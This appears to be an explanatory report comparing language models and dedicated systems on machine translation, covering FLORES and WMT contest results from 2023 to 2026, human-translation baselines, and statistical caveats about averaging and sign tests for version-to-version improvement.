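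In *ChatGPT MT*, Robinson, Ogayo and colleagues (2023) did use the full model. They translated 1,012 FLORES-200 sentences from English into each of 203 languages with ChatGPT, and compared the results with NLLB's published scores for 201 of them. NLLB scored higher in 169 languages, or 84.1%. With five examples in the prompt, ChatGPT outscored NLLB in 47% of high-resource languages but only 6% of low-resource ones.

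GPT-4 cost 20 times as much as ChatGPT, so Robinson and colleagues tested it on only 20 languages, chosen to cover the range from ChatGPT's worst results to its best relative to NLLB. GPT-4 beat ChatGPT in all 20, by an average of 6.5 points on chrF++. The gain was 17.9 points for Hausa, a West African language, and 0.4 for French, which matches the pattern in the spBLEU scores. GPT-4 beat the full NLLB in five of the 20 languages and tied with it in one, but that share does not apply to languages in general because the team selected these 20 to cover a range of results.

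Google Translate was stronger still. In the 11 of those 20 languages that it supported, it scored below GPT-4 only in Romanian, by 0.3 points. Zhu and colleagues also found a large gap between GPT-4 and Google Translate. From the six Romance languages that Google supported into English, Google averaged 47.9 and GPT-4 45.7. The team's published averages for all eight Romance languages are 35.69 for Google and 47.29 for GPT-4, but Google's is so low because the team included a score of −1 for each of the two languages it did not support, Asturian and Occitan.

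Later models have closed much of this gap. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) compared Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general language model, with two dedicated translation systems, the 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB and MADLAD-400-10B. Gemini scored highest from English into every language in that test, on both spBLEU and chrF++. But when *LingBench++* (2025) tested the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash on part of FLORES-200, the model often returned no text for languages such as Tamasheq, Nuer and Kabiyé. The empty answers may come from a setting or a filter rather than an inability to translate these languages.

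### Other tests from the same period

This benchmark used 100 sentences and one prompt format, so its results could be misleading. Several other teams tested the same OpenAI models with different texts and prompts. They mostly confirmed that GPT-4 was a real improvement, but also found cases where an OpenAI model translated worse than an older one.

*How Good Are GPT Models at Machine Translation?* (Hendy, Abdelrehim and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT with two slightly older OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. It used eight translation directions from WMT's 2022 test, which came out after the period covered by the models' training data. Text-davinci-003 beat text-davinci-002 in all eight. But on COMET-22, ChatGPT beat text-davinci-003 in only two directions, tied in two and lost in four.

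The worst loss was from English into Russian, where text-davinci-002 scored 85.4, text-davinci-003 scored 86.7 and ChatGPT scored 77.6. That drop is far too large to be noise on a test of 2,037 sentences, and BLEU and chrF also fell sharply. Hendy and colleagues noted that the three models behaved differently, but said the reasons were unclear without more information about their training.

Whether ChatGPT improved on text-davinci-003 overall depends on the metric, though. ChatGPT scored higher on BLEU in five of the eight directions, which suggests progress, while COMET suggests a decline. Both metrics rank the two models the same way for Russian. Text-davinci-003 was also weak in low-resource languages on both metrics. From English into Icelandic and Hausa, it scored well below the best WMT systems even with examples in the prompt.

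Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT A Good Translator?*, began testing ChatGPT within weeks of its release. They had to paste sentences into the website, so they used only 50 per direction. GPT-4 beat the original ChatGPT in all six directions they tried, by between 2.3 and 7.0 BLEU points. After an update in January 2023, ChatGPT's score fell from 34.5 to 30.8 from German into Chinese, and from 30.8 to 27.5 from Romanian into Chinese. With 50 sentences, drops of this size could be chance, especially as both directions share the same Chinese references. But the team also noticed the updated model leaving out parts of sentences, which is some reason to think the decline was real.

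They also had people judge the output, which Zhu and colleagues did not do in their main comparison. Three annotators ranked English translations of 50 Chinese sentences without knowing which system had produced each one, and they could give ties.

| | Google Translate | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked first, out of 50 | 20 | 11 | 32 |
| Errors found | 31 | 36 | 13 |
| BLEU | 31.7 | 24.7 | 28.5 |

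People preferred GPT-4 to Google Translate, even though Google Translate scored three BLEU points higher. Part of the reason is that BLEU penalizes valid paraphrases. ChatGPT, for example, lost points for spelling out a full name for an American broadcaster where the reference has "PBS". Jiao and colleagues suggested that GPT-4's wording also differed more from the references. If so, the spBLEU comparisons with NLLB and Google Translate understate how good GPT-4 was, at least in well-resourced languages, though fifty sentences in one direction are too few to show by how much.

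Two more studies found that GPT-4's lead was smaller or absent under some conditions. *Adaptive Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023) gave the models two example translations of similar sentences. From English into French, GPT-4 led text-davinci-003 by 2.5 points on word overlap without the examples, but with them both models scored about 49.8. From English into Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, GPT-4 led with and without the examples.

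The other study, *ChatGPT as a Translation Engine* (2025), comes from the Japanese translation company Yaraku and covers Japanese and English. ChatGPT scored higher on automatic metrics with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4. Human annotators, who marked and weighted each error using the MQM method, found the older model more accurate and the newer one more fluent. The older model's accuracy would be a reason to keep it for a contract or a medical leaflet.

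The way researchers ask for a translation can matter more than any of these differences between versions. When Robinson and colleagues asked ChatGPT for Serbian in Cyrillic script without giving examples, it scored 1.4 on spBLEU. It scored 30.4 when Zhu and colleagues gave it eight examples. Without examples, ChatGPT most likely wrote Serbian in Latin letters, which is also correct but matches almost nothing in a Cyrillic reference.

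### Which version of "later is better" holds up

The frontier claim, that the best available translation keeps improving, is true of language models in this period. For translation from English, averaged over all 101 languages, the best score was at first 7.1, from XGLM-7.5B, and OPT-175B did not beat it. ChatGPT raised the record to 22.7 and GPT-4 raised it to 27.1, which the later LLaMA2-7B did not beat. The whole increase came from two models that one company released less than four months apart, so a smooth line fitted to these scores would describe only that company's progress over that time.

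If dedicated translation systems are counted, GPT-4 did not set a record on average, though it did in some directions. Over the same languages, NLLB-1.3B averaged 31.9 from English and Google Translate averaged 35.5. NLLB dates from July 2022, before ChatGPT. The study shows language models quickly catching up with a standard that other systems had already reached.

The evidence is mixed on whether each release in a model family translates better than the last. GPT-4 was better than ChatGPT in nearly every comparison, but ChatGPT was not clearly better than text-davinci-003. Results for Meta's models were also mixed. *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation* (2023) tested the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA and LLaMA2 on five languages without example translations. LLaMA2 was better at translating into English, with an average BLEU of 26.4 against 23.0. When translating from English,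 its BLEU was slightly lower, at 13.9 against 14.6, but its COMET score was slightly higher.

Later models usually beat earlier ones in this data, but not always. The five models usually compared form ten pairs, each with 24 averages, which gives 240 comparisons. The later model won 172 of them, or 72%. Of the 68 it lost, 48 were LLaMA2-7B losing to the two OpenAI models, 12 were OPT-175B losing to XGLM-7.5B, and 7 were LLaMA2-7B losing to XGLM-7.5B. Adding Falcon-7B, a small model released after GPT-4, lowers the later model's share of wins to about 58%.

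## What have human judges found in the yearly translation contests since GPT-4?

The 2023 comparisons relied mostly on automatic scores for translations of public texts. WMT's contests from 2023 to 2026 used new texts and human judges each year, so they are the best record of how people have ranked language models' translations since GPT-4.

Entries in these contests often share first place in a translation direction. The organisers sort the entries by average human score, then test whether the gaps between them could be due to chance. Entries that the test cannot separate fall into the same cluster, and every entry in the top cluster counts as a winner. The 2025 results also give each entry a range of ranks. A range of 1–1 means the entry was alone in first place, while 1–3 means the test could not separate it from the others in the top three.

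| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions judged by people | 14 | 11 | 16 | 23 |
| Entries | about 19 teams | 28 teams, plus 12 systems run by the organisers | 36 teams, plus 24 systems run by the organisers | 48 systems in the human ratings |
| Judging method | DA+SQM | ESA | ESA (MQM in two directions) | contrastive ESA |
| Leading system | none across the board | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 9 directions | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14 directions | several close together |
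| Human translations | worse than most systems from Chinese to English | top cluster in 7 of 11 directions | top cluster in 6 of 15 directions | highest average score |

The last two entries for 2026 come from an unofficial calculation over 16 of the 23 directions, and only six of those 16 had human translations.

### 2023: GPT-4 against dedicated systems

Only two entries in the 2023 contest used large language models, and one was GPT-4. Professional annotators compared each translation with the source text and scored it on a labelled scale from 0 to 100, a method called DA+SQM (direct assessment with a scalar quality metric). *Findings of the 2023 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT23)* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2023) reported that the language models did well in most translation directions. But GPT-4 ranked below dedicated translation systems when translating from English into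 Czech and Russian.

That fits the FLORES scores, where GPT-4 did about as well as a small version of NLLB when translating from English into Slavic languages. GPT-4's results were also mixed in extra tests that other researchers contributed to the contest. It translated informal posts by internet users well, but had trouble with legal text and with choosing the right grammatical gender for a speaker. Two entries are too few to show how language models compared with one another.

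### 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a specialised rival

A year later, most teams used a language model somewhere in their system, usually one they had trained further for translation. The organisers also ran eight language models and four online translation services, so a company's model could appear in the ranking even if the company hadn't entered it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June, won nine of the 11 directions. Kocmi and colleagues credited Unbabel's Tower-70B, a specialised translation model that had led the automatic ranking, with eight wins. If both counts refer to the overall ranking, the two systems must have tied for first place in at least six directions, since their wins total 17.

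Ties were also common further down the ranking. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) re-examined part of the English–Russian contest, comparing eight entries, including a human translation. The official scores for that sample put seven of the eight in one cluster. The full set of scores added only one more cluster, which separated the human translation from the rest. The study's more detailed rating method separated all eight in one of its rankings, so some of the ties in 2024 may have come from the judging method rather than from systems being equally good.

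### 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro pulls ahead

The 2025 contest covered about 30 directions, and people judged 16 of them. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won 14 directions, and in many of them its rank range was 1–1. Its lead was much clearer than Claude's had been the year before.

None of the other large commercial models came close to that record. The table lists each system's best result in any direction.

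| System | Best rank range | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1–1 | many |
| GPT-4.1 | 1–3 | Czech to Ukrainian |
| Claude 4 | 2–4 | Czech to German |
| Mistral Medium | 2–5 | English to Japanese |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2–6 | Czech to German |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4–5 | English to Maasai |

*WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (2025), a set of slides by Konstantin Dranch, one of the organisers, also puts OpenAI's model second by number of wins. Claude 4 never came first, although its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had led in 2024. The organisers did not run Claude 3.5 Sonnet again, so the result doesn't show that Claude became a worse translator. But a later release date did not guarantee a higher rank, since Google had first released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, two months before Anthropic released Claude 4.

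The way the organisers ran the models may have helped Gemini. They gave every language model the same prompt, without example translations, and asked for a whole document at once. If a model lost the paragraph breaks, they had it translate each paragraph separately. GPT-4.1 translated 97% of the text as whole documents, and Claude 4 translated 68% that way. The organisers also left Gemini's thinking mode on, but turned it off for Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, to avoid errors in collecting its output. Gemini produced 16.4 million tokens for the main test, at an estimated cost of $251, while GPT-4.1 produced 3.5 million, at an estimated $32.

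The organisers used automatic metrics to choose about 18 systems per direction for human evaluation, starting with the best eight "constrained" systems, which have public weights and at most 20 billion parameters. A good system could therefore be left out if its metric scores understated its quality.

The metrics also overvalued some systems. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter translation model from Tencent, came first in all but one direction on the automatic ranking, but human judges placed it considerably lower. Tower-70B had dropped in the same way in 2024. Shy-hunyuan-MT still reached the top cluster among constrained systems in ten directions.

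The top-ranked system did not always produce usable translations. From English into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, the best entry averaged 11.5 points out of 100. The annotators for Maasai also agreed very little, with a correlation of 0.17 between their scores, compared with 0.69 for Icelandic.

### 2026: several systems close together

For 2026, WMT planned to drop the automatic selection and have people rate almost every entry. To make this feasible, the organisers intended to use dynamic sampling, in which early ratings determine which systems get more ratings later. They also planned to run fewer commercial models themselves, so a well-known model's absence from the results is not evidence about its quality.

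Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, studied how such sampling can work. In one version, annotators first rate every system on a few passages. After that, a program picks the next system to rate at random, with a probability that depends on its current rank k. With 40 systems, the probability is

p(k) = (1/k) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/40)

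The current leader gets about 23% of the later ratings and the last-place system gets 0.6%, whereas an equal split would give each system 2.5%. In simulations based on WMT data, this kind of sampling ranked the best systems more accurately for the same number of ratings. However, it makes the scores for weak systems less precise.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026), by one of the participating teams, analyses the human ratings that the organisers released. The team's system generated translations with seven models and used automatic metrics to choose among them. The team recalculated the scores for the 16 translation directions it had entered, so its ranking is not the official one.

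They named six systems as the strongest. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 are general models from Google and OpenAI. Lumen is a specialised model in Alibaba's Qwen-MT line, and UvA-MT comes from the University of Amsterdam. The other two, TRIVE and Wayfinder, are agents, which use language models in several steps to produce and check a translation.

The table shows how far each system scored above the team's entry on passages where annotators rated both. The team's entry used a translation from GPT-5.5 or Gemini in the first group of passages, and one from a model with public weights in the second.

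| System | Lead in the first group (4,912 passages) | Lead in the second group (2,541 passages) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.4 | 17.3 |
| TRIVE | 1.7 | 16.5 |
| Wayfinder | 1.9 | 16.1 |
| Lumen | 2.1 | 15.2 |
| UvA-MT | −0.1 | 14.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.9 | 14.4 |

Lumen had the largest lead in the first group, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest in the second. The top four systems in the first group were within 0.7 points of each other, and the annotators rated each system on a slightly different set of passages, so gaps this small do not show which system is best.

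Some rankings also depend on the averaging method. A spoken document was a single passage, while a software document could contain up to 37. In the ratings of the team's entry, speech therefore made up 20% of the passages but 66% of the documents. The entry came 13th of 44 when the team averaged over passages and 20th when they averaged within each document first. With the same change, machine translations that people had corrected rose from eighth place to second.

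### When an older or smaller system won

The contests contain several clear exceptions to the idea that a newer or larger model translates better. The first came in 2023, when GPT-4 lost to dedicated systems. Such losses were rarer by 2025. According to Dranch, dedicated services such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below large language models on every task. This cannot be true of every language model, because one of the anonymous online services came third or fourth in translation from English into Serbian, ahead of several entries built on language models.

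NLLB, which Meta had released in 2022, still beat some other entries. The organisers ran a version with 3.3 billion parameters, and it ranked 8–10 among the 19 entries that people rated for translation from English into Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal. About half the entries did worse, including a model built on LLaMA2 and specially trained for Bhojpuri, which ranked 13–15.

Algharb is the best 2025 example of a small model beating a large one. Its developers at Alibaba started from Qwen3-14B, trained it further for translation, and had it choose among many candidate translations. From English into Chinese it ranked 1–1, ahead of everything else that people rated. Qwen3-235B, a model from the same family with about 17 times as many parameters, ranked 6–11. The result deserves some caution, because the correlation between annotators' scores in this direction was only 0.23. However,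 the judges rated almost 400 translations per system, which evens out much of the disagreement between individual scores.

Two versions of Tower+, Unbabel's successor to Tower, allow a similar comparison within one model family. From English into Icelandic, the 9-billion-parameter version ranked sixth, above the 72-billion-parameter version, which ranked 8–10. Both used the organisers' general prompt, which may not suit models that expect a particular format. Erlendur, an Icelandic entry that used the previous year's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to correct translations, ranked 3–4 in the same direction.

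The most recent case is Lumen, which its developers built from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, according to *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026). Four teams had already used models of that size in the 2025 contest. Lumen's developers trained it in several stages and added a final check for structural errors. In Kanojia and colleagues' figures, Lumen was about 3 points ahead of GPT-5.5 in the first group of passages and about 1 point ahead in the second. The team used a version of GPT-5.5 from April 2026, about a year newer than the Qwen3 model.

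On spoken documents, however, GPT-5.5 led Lumen by almost 2 points in the first group, and the two were level in the second. Teams that prepare for the contest also have an advantage. Lumen's developers trained it to follow the kinds of instruction that WMT attached to the texts, whereas a general model relied on the prompt alone.

Other specialised models did much worse. The team's entry included translations from Google's TranslateGemma and Tencent's 7-billion-parameter HY-MT1.5, which annotators gave average scores of 54 and 53. The entry's translations from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 averaged 81 and 79. The comparison is a little unfair, because the scores come from different documents and the two specialised models ran on their own fixed prompts, without the instructions that the contest expected translations to follow. Even so, a gap of about 25 points is too large to dismiss. Specialisation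 helped Lumen and Algharb compete with larger models, but it does not reliably have that effect.

### How the systems compare with human translators

Claims that machines translate as well as people are older than ChatGPT. In March 2018, researchers at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English, by which they meant that people's ratings showed no statistically significant difference between its translations and human ones. This is a weak standard, because a test with few ratings can miss a real difference.

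Other researchers found more specific problems within months. Samuel Läubli and colleagues asked professional translators to compare the same system's output with human translations. The translators had no clear preference on accuracy when they saw single sentences, but they preferred the human versions when they saw whole documents, partly because inconsistencies between sentences became visible. Antonio Toral and colleagues pointed out that about half of the Chinese test text had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler. The human translations did better than the system's on text originally written in Chinese.

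The claim of general parity did not hold up against these objections, but the dispute led to better tests. WMT's organisers cite Toral's and Läubli's work as a reason to use only texts originally written in the source language. They now also show annotators the surrounding document. A system that beats a human translation in a recent contest has therefore passed a harder test than the 2018 one.

The human translation can still be poor. In 2023, the organisers suspected that an agency had produced its Hebrew and English translations by correcting machine output, which the agency denied. The human translation from Chinese into English was worse than most of the automatic ones. In 2024, an automatic check based on GPT-4 found many errors in the English–Hindi human translation. The agency that produced it insisted that it was flawless, and the human judges later put it in the third cluster.

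With those reservations, human translations reached the top cluster in seven of 11 directions (64%) in 2024 and six of 15 (40%) in 2025. Only about half of the 2025 directions had also been in the 2024 contest, so the fall may not mean that machines were catching up. Four of the directions in both contests allow a better comparison. Human translations from English into Icelandic and Japanese were in the top cluster both times, while those into Czech and Russian fell from the top cluster to the third.

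Better machines may explain part of that fall, but the human translation into Russian may also have been weaker than the year before. Two LLM judges gave it the lowest average score of the 13 human translations the organisers checked this way. In Icelandic, human judges in 2025 still scored the human translation about 20 points above the best system, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In 2026, human translation from scratch had the highest average in Kanojia and colleagues' ranking, however they calculated it. But its average covered only six translation directions, including English to German, Icelandic and Japanese, while most systems' averages covered all 16. The ranking is therefore only weak evidence that people still translate better than the best systems across all 16 directions.

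Machine translation corrected by people, the usual way of working in much of the translation industry, scored lower than human translation from scratch. Six of the participating systems also scored above it when the team averaged over passages. Part of the reason is that annotators marked fewer major errors per passage in the translations from scratch (0.30, compared with 0.36), although they marked more errors overall (1.22, compared with 0.81). Someone correcting machine output may fix small slips but overlook a serious mistranslation that reads well.

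*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the same contest with an LLM judge, which placed corrected machine output ahead of translation from scratch. One explanation in the paper is that the judge favours polished text. Another is that it penalises freer choices and is more tolerant of translations that stay close to the structure of the source, as corrected machine output does. If the second explanation is right, rankings by LLM judges underestimate the gap between systems and good human translators.

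### Why the points do not add up to a trend

These contests show which system led in a given year and roughly how close the leaders came to a human translation, but not how many points translation improved between years. Zhu and colleagues could subtract ChatGPT's score from GPT-4's because both models had translated the same sentences, but WMT's judges have never rated the 2024 and 2025 leaders on the same texts.

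The statistical model that Zouhar and colleagues use to fill in missing ratings makes the problem clear. They treat the score of system m on passage x as

r(x, m) = q(m) + d(x) + ε

where q is the system's quality, d is how much the passage raises or lowers scores, and ε is random error. Within one contest, researchers can estimate q and d separately because many systems translate the same passages. Between contests, the difference between two leaders' average scores is approximately

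[q(new) − q(old)] + [d(new texts) − d(old texts)] + [j(new method) − j(old method)]

where j is the effect of the judging method. Only the first bracket is progress, and the scores give only the total.

The other two brackets can easily be larger than a year's progress. In 2025, the best entry from English into Estonian averaged 84.9 over four kinds of text, including 96.8 on fiction and 71.0 on speech. If speech had made up half of the test, with the other three kinds sharing the rest equally, the same translations would have averaged 80.3, a drop of 4.6 points. The organisers changed the mix of texts from year to year, and in 2025 they deliberately chose harder ones.

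The judging method also changed almost every year, so neither scores nor the number of ties can be compared across years. In 2024, Kocmi and colleagues found that ESA separated systems into 37% more clusters than the 2023 method did, with half as many annotations. A year may therefore have fewer ties only because its method was better at telling systems apart. Annotators also differed between languages, from professional translators for Estonian to a paid online crowd for Russian and Ukrainian.

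Changes in rank are easier to interpret than changes in points, because a score of 85 may not mean the same thing in two different contests. Dedicated translation systems beat GPT-4 in some directions in 2023, but two years later they mostly ranked behind the best language models. Ranks still depend on which systems took part.

To measure how much systems have improved, the organisers would have to run some of the same systems in every contest, so that scores could be compared across years. The version of NLLB they ran in 2025 would be suitable because its weights are public. Even with the same systems, the comparison would only be approximate, because harder texts may lower a weak model's scores more than a strong one's.

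## Does each new version beat the one it replaces, in every language?

The yearly contests cannot show whether a model family improves, because their texts and judging methods keep changing. Finding out requires running the old and new versions on the same test and scoring both with the same measure.

### Hy-MT2 and Hy-MT3

In *Hy-MT3* (November 2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team ran a large-scale comparison of the company's second and third generations of translation models at three sizes: 1.8 billion, 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network (about 3 billion parameters) for each token. Tencent ran the tests itself and chose the measures.

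The team used four sets of texts. Two came from FLORES-200. One of these covers all 1,056 translation directions among 33 languages, and the other pairs 64 more languages, which the team calls lower-resource, with Chinese and English. The third set has 20 of the WMT26 directions. The fourth has ten directions between Mandarin and five other languages of China: Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh in Arabic script, and Cantonese.

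For these tests, a TransRubric score is the average from two LLM judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a large Qwen3.5 model. The team also used the simpler GEMBA prompt with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Both measures compare the translation with a reference. The table shows how many points each model size gained between generations.

| Texts | 30B, TransRubric | 30B, GEMBA | 7B, TransRubric | 7B, GEMBA | 1.8B, TransRubric | 1.8B, GEMBA |
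|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese with 32 languages | +3.6 | +0.3 | +5.8 | +1.0 | +5.1 | +2.6 |
| English with 31 languages | +2.8 | +0.5 | +3.7 | +1.2 | +5.4 | +2.9 |
| Those 31 with each other | +3.8 | +0.6 | +5.8 | +1.4 | +6.3 | +3.2 |
| Chinese with 64 lower-resource languages | +27.6 | +20.2 | +50.6 | +40.1 | +49.0 | +44.8 |
| English with 64 lower-resource languages | +25.0 | +19.7 | +51.5 | +41.2 | +50.5 | +44.1 |
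| WMT26 | +12.6 | +5.7 | +15.4 | +10.6 | +17.0 | +14.6 |
| Mandarin with minority languages | +4.3 | +0.6 | +3.9 | −0.2 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

The later model scored higher in 40 of these 42 comparisons. By far the largest gains came in the 64 lower-resource languages, none of which Hy-MT2 supported. On TransRubric, the 30B model's overall average, which gives the four sets equal weight, rose from 76.75 to 88.50. The 64 languages Tencent added account for 56% of that rise.

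The models improved more on TransRubric than on GEMBA. On the WMT26 texts, the 30B model went from 73.03 to 85.63 on TransRubric and from 75.39 to 81.07 on GEMBA. In the 33 languages that both generations support, it gained around three or four points on TransRubric and about half a point on GEMBA.

One possible reason is that GEMBA's scores bunch together near the top. Hy-MT2's 30B model already scored about 90 in most of those 33 languages, and no model in the comparison scored much above 93. Another is that the team built TransRubric partly to guide its own development work, so the new models may be tuned to it, as Tower-70B may have been to its metrics. The team published no human ratings comparing the two generations, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. There is much less doubt that Hy-MT3 is better, because it also scored higher on GEMBA almost everywhere.

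The exceptions are the two smaller models on Mandarin and the minority languages, where their scores rose on TransRubric and fell slightly on GEMBA. A drop of 0.2 points is negligible, and a drop of 1.4 may not mean much either. The measures also seem less reliable on this set. GPT-6.1-Sol, which the team ran for comparison, scored 92 on TransRubric and 72 on GEMBA here, but its two scores differed by only about three points in the 33 main languages. Someone who reads Tibetan or Uyghur would have to check which measure is more accurate.

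Comparisons between companies depend more on the choice of judge. In thinking mode, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash led by almost two points on TransRubric, where it is one of the two judges, but came fourth on GEMBA, 0.57 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Qwen3.8-Max came fifth on both measures even though its developer also made the other TransRubric judge, so a connection to a judge does not always help. Tencent made neither judge, so bias towards a judge's own writing does not obviously explain Hy-MT3's lead over Hy-MT2.

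A model can also improve on average while doing worse on some texts. The team used TransRubric to score translations of 5,000 texts from real use, this time without references. Hy-MT3's 30B model averaged 91.30 and its predecessor 83.62. The new version scored higher on 58.9% of the texts, lower on 15.5%, and the same on the rest, though part of the 15.5% is due to noise in the judges' scores.

### Releases that did not improve

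In the same tables, one later model scored lower than an earlier one from the same family. Alibaba released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in April 2026 and launched the Qwen3.8 line in August. Without thinking mode, Qwen3.8-27B scored below the older model on all seven groups of texts and on both measures. Its TransRubric average was 68.47, compared with 71.55 for the older model.

However, this is not a like-for-like comparison. The older model stores 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Judging by its name, the newer one is an ordinary network that uses all of its 27 billion parameters for each token. If so, it stores fewer parameters but does about nine times as much work per token, and neither model is the obvious replacement for the other. The newer model also did better on other tasks, scoring 85.46 to the older model's 84.53 on the texts from real use and 79.52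 to 74.75 on a test of following translation instructions.

OpenAI's models show a similar unevenness. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models to choose a translator for a study of how to remove facts from language models. Each model translated English questions and answers about invented authors. GPT-5.4 then compared each translation with one from NLLB-200, without knowing which was which, and picked the better one. The table lists the eight OpenAI candidates in order of version number.

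| Model | Languages judged | Average win rate against NLLB |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40 | 87.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40 | 88.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 35 | 87.2% |
| GPT-5-chat | 40 | 82.4% |
| GPT-5 | 30 | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40 | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 40 | 94.8% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 40 | 84.9% |

GPT-5-chat did worse than GPT-4o in the same 40 languages, and GPT-5.1 did no better than GPT-4.1. GPT-5.4-nano, the newest model in the table, had the lowest score after GPT-5-chat, but it is a small version built to be cheap. The win rate rose by more than 12 points from GPT-5-chat to GPT-5.2-chat, which is the closest to a fair comparison between generations.

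GPT-5's figure is harder to compare because it covers only 30 languages. If it had won 85% of the time in the other ten, its average would have been 92.1%. Win rates against NLLB also compare GPT models only indirectly, since a model that already beats NLLB on most sentences can improve without winning more often. The judge is itself a GPT model, which may raise all the win rates, though it is less clear why this would help one GPT version more than another.

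There is less evidence for Claude and Gemini. The Hunyuan team tested only one Claude model. It tested two Gemini models, but never on the same texts, so its tables cannot show whether either family improved. WMT will not fill this gap soon, because the organisers plan to focus their own benchmarking of language models on those with open weights (Kocmi, 2026, *WMT26 General MT shared task*).

### How an average can rise while languages get worse

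An overall average depends on how its author weights the translation directions. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, another of Alibaba's August models, averaged 76.50 on TransRubric without thinking mode, about five points more than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which averaged 71.55. But in the 33 main languages, the newer model scored about three points lower on average, and it also scored lower on GEMBA.

The gain appears because the Hunyuan team weighted its four test sets equally. The set with minority languages has 10 directions and the main FLORES set has 1,056, so each direction in the smaller set counts about 106 times as much. If every direction counted equally, the newer model would average 81.1 and the older one 82.3. Both weightings are reasonable, since a company that serves speakers of Tibetan and Uyghur might prefer to weight the sets equally, while one that translates between Polish and Korean would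 learn more from weighting the directions equally.

Even with equal weights, an average can hide losses. *Multilingual Machine Translation with Open Large Language Models at Practical Scale* (Cui, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested several pairs of successive models on FLORES-200. It used the X=Y prompt with five example translations and gave a score for each direction between English and 27 other languages. The models are now old, but few newer studies give results in such detail.

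In translation from English, Qwen2.5-7B had an average spBLEU score of 22.7, up from 21.7 for Qwen2-7B. The gain was more than five points for both Arabic and Turkish. But scores fell both into and out of English for Bengali, Burmese, Dutch, Khmer, Tagalog and Urdu. The largest drop was for Tagalog, from 11.1 to 8.1 in translation from English. The losses for Dutch are tiny and could easily be due to chance.

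Most of the other losses are probably real. Cui and colleagues also had the models translate WMT texts from 2024 and scored the results with xCOMET and CometKiwi. Qwen2.5 again scored lower than Qwen2 on both metrics when translating from English into Bengali, Burmese, Khmer, Tagalog and Urdu. A Tagalog speaker who upgraded because the average score had risen would have got worse translations, although neither version translated well.

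On COMET, Qwen2.5 beat Qwen2 in 18 of the 27 directions from English, but its average was lower (75.2 against 75.7) because most of its wins were small and it lost about six points each in Burmese, Tagalog and Urdu. Qwen2.5 also won about two thirds of directions on spBLEU, but its average on that metric was higher than Qwen2's.

### A test of "consistently"

Developers often describe a new model as consistently better without saying what would count against the claim. A simple way to check is to count the translation directions in which the new version scores higher and test whether chance could explain the count. Statisticians call this a sign test because it uses only the sign of each difference, not its size.

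Suppose that the new version is neither better nor worse, so that each score is as likely to rise as to fall. After leaving out ties, let n be the number of directions and k the larger of the two counts, rises or falls. The probability of a split at least this uneven is

p = 2 × [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] ÷ 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k directions out of n. The factor of 2 is there because an equally uneven split in the old version's favour would have been just as surprising.

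From Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, the spBLEU score rose in 37 of the 54 translation directions and fell in 17. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.009).

That overstates the evidence, because the directions are not independent. They all use the same FLORES sentences, and a model that is weak in Urdu will translate badly both into and out of it. It is more cautious to count each language as one case and add up its two changes. Qwen2.5 then wins in 19 of 27 languages and p rises to 0.05, which is borderline.

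The table does the same for two other pairs in the study.

| Earlier and later model | Directions up | Directions down | Languages up, of 27 | p, by language | Average change from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | 37 | 17 | 19 | 0.05 | +1.0 |
| Llama3-8B, Llama3.1-8B | 47 (one tie) | 6 | 26 | 0.0000004 | +0.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo | 54 | 0 | 27 | 0.00000001 | +4.8 |

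Llama3.1 gained less on average than Qwen2.5, but its gains were much more consistent. It scored lower than its predecessor in six translation directions, never by more than half a point, whereas Qwen2.5 dropped by more than a full point in seven.

The sign test counts a gain of 0.01 as much as a gain of 10. In two of the 26 languages where Llama3.1 improved, the gain was about a hundredth of a point. The test can show that an improvement is widespread, but not that it is large enough to notice.

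Passing this test is also weak evidence that a new version is better in every language. With 54 directions, 35 wins are enough to bring p below 0.05, so a new version could pass while doing worse in 19. Passing supports the claim that the new version wins more often than it loses. To claim more, a developer should also name the languages in which the score fell by more than the margin of error.

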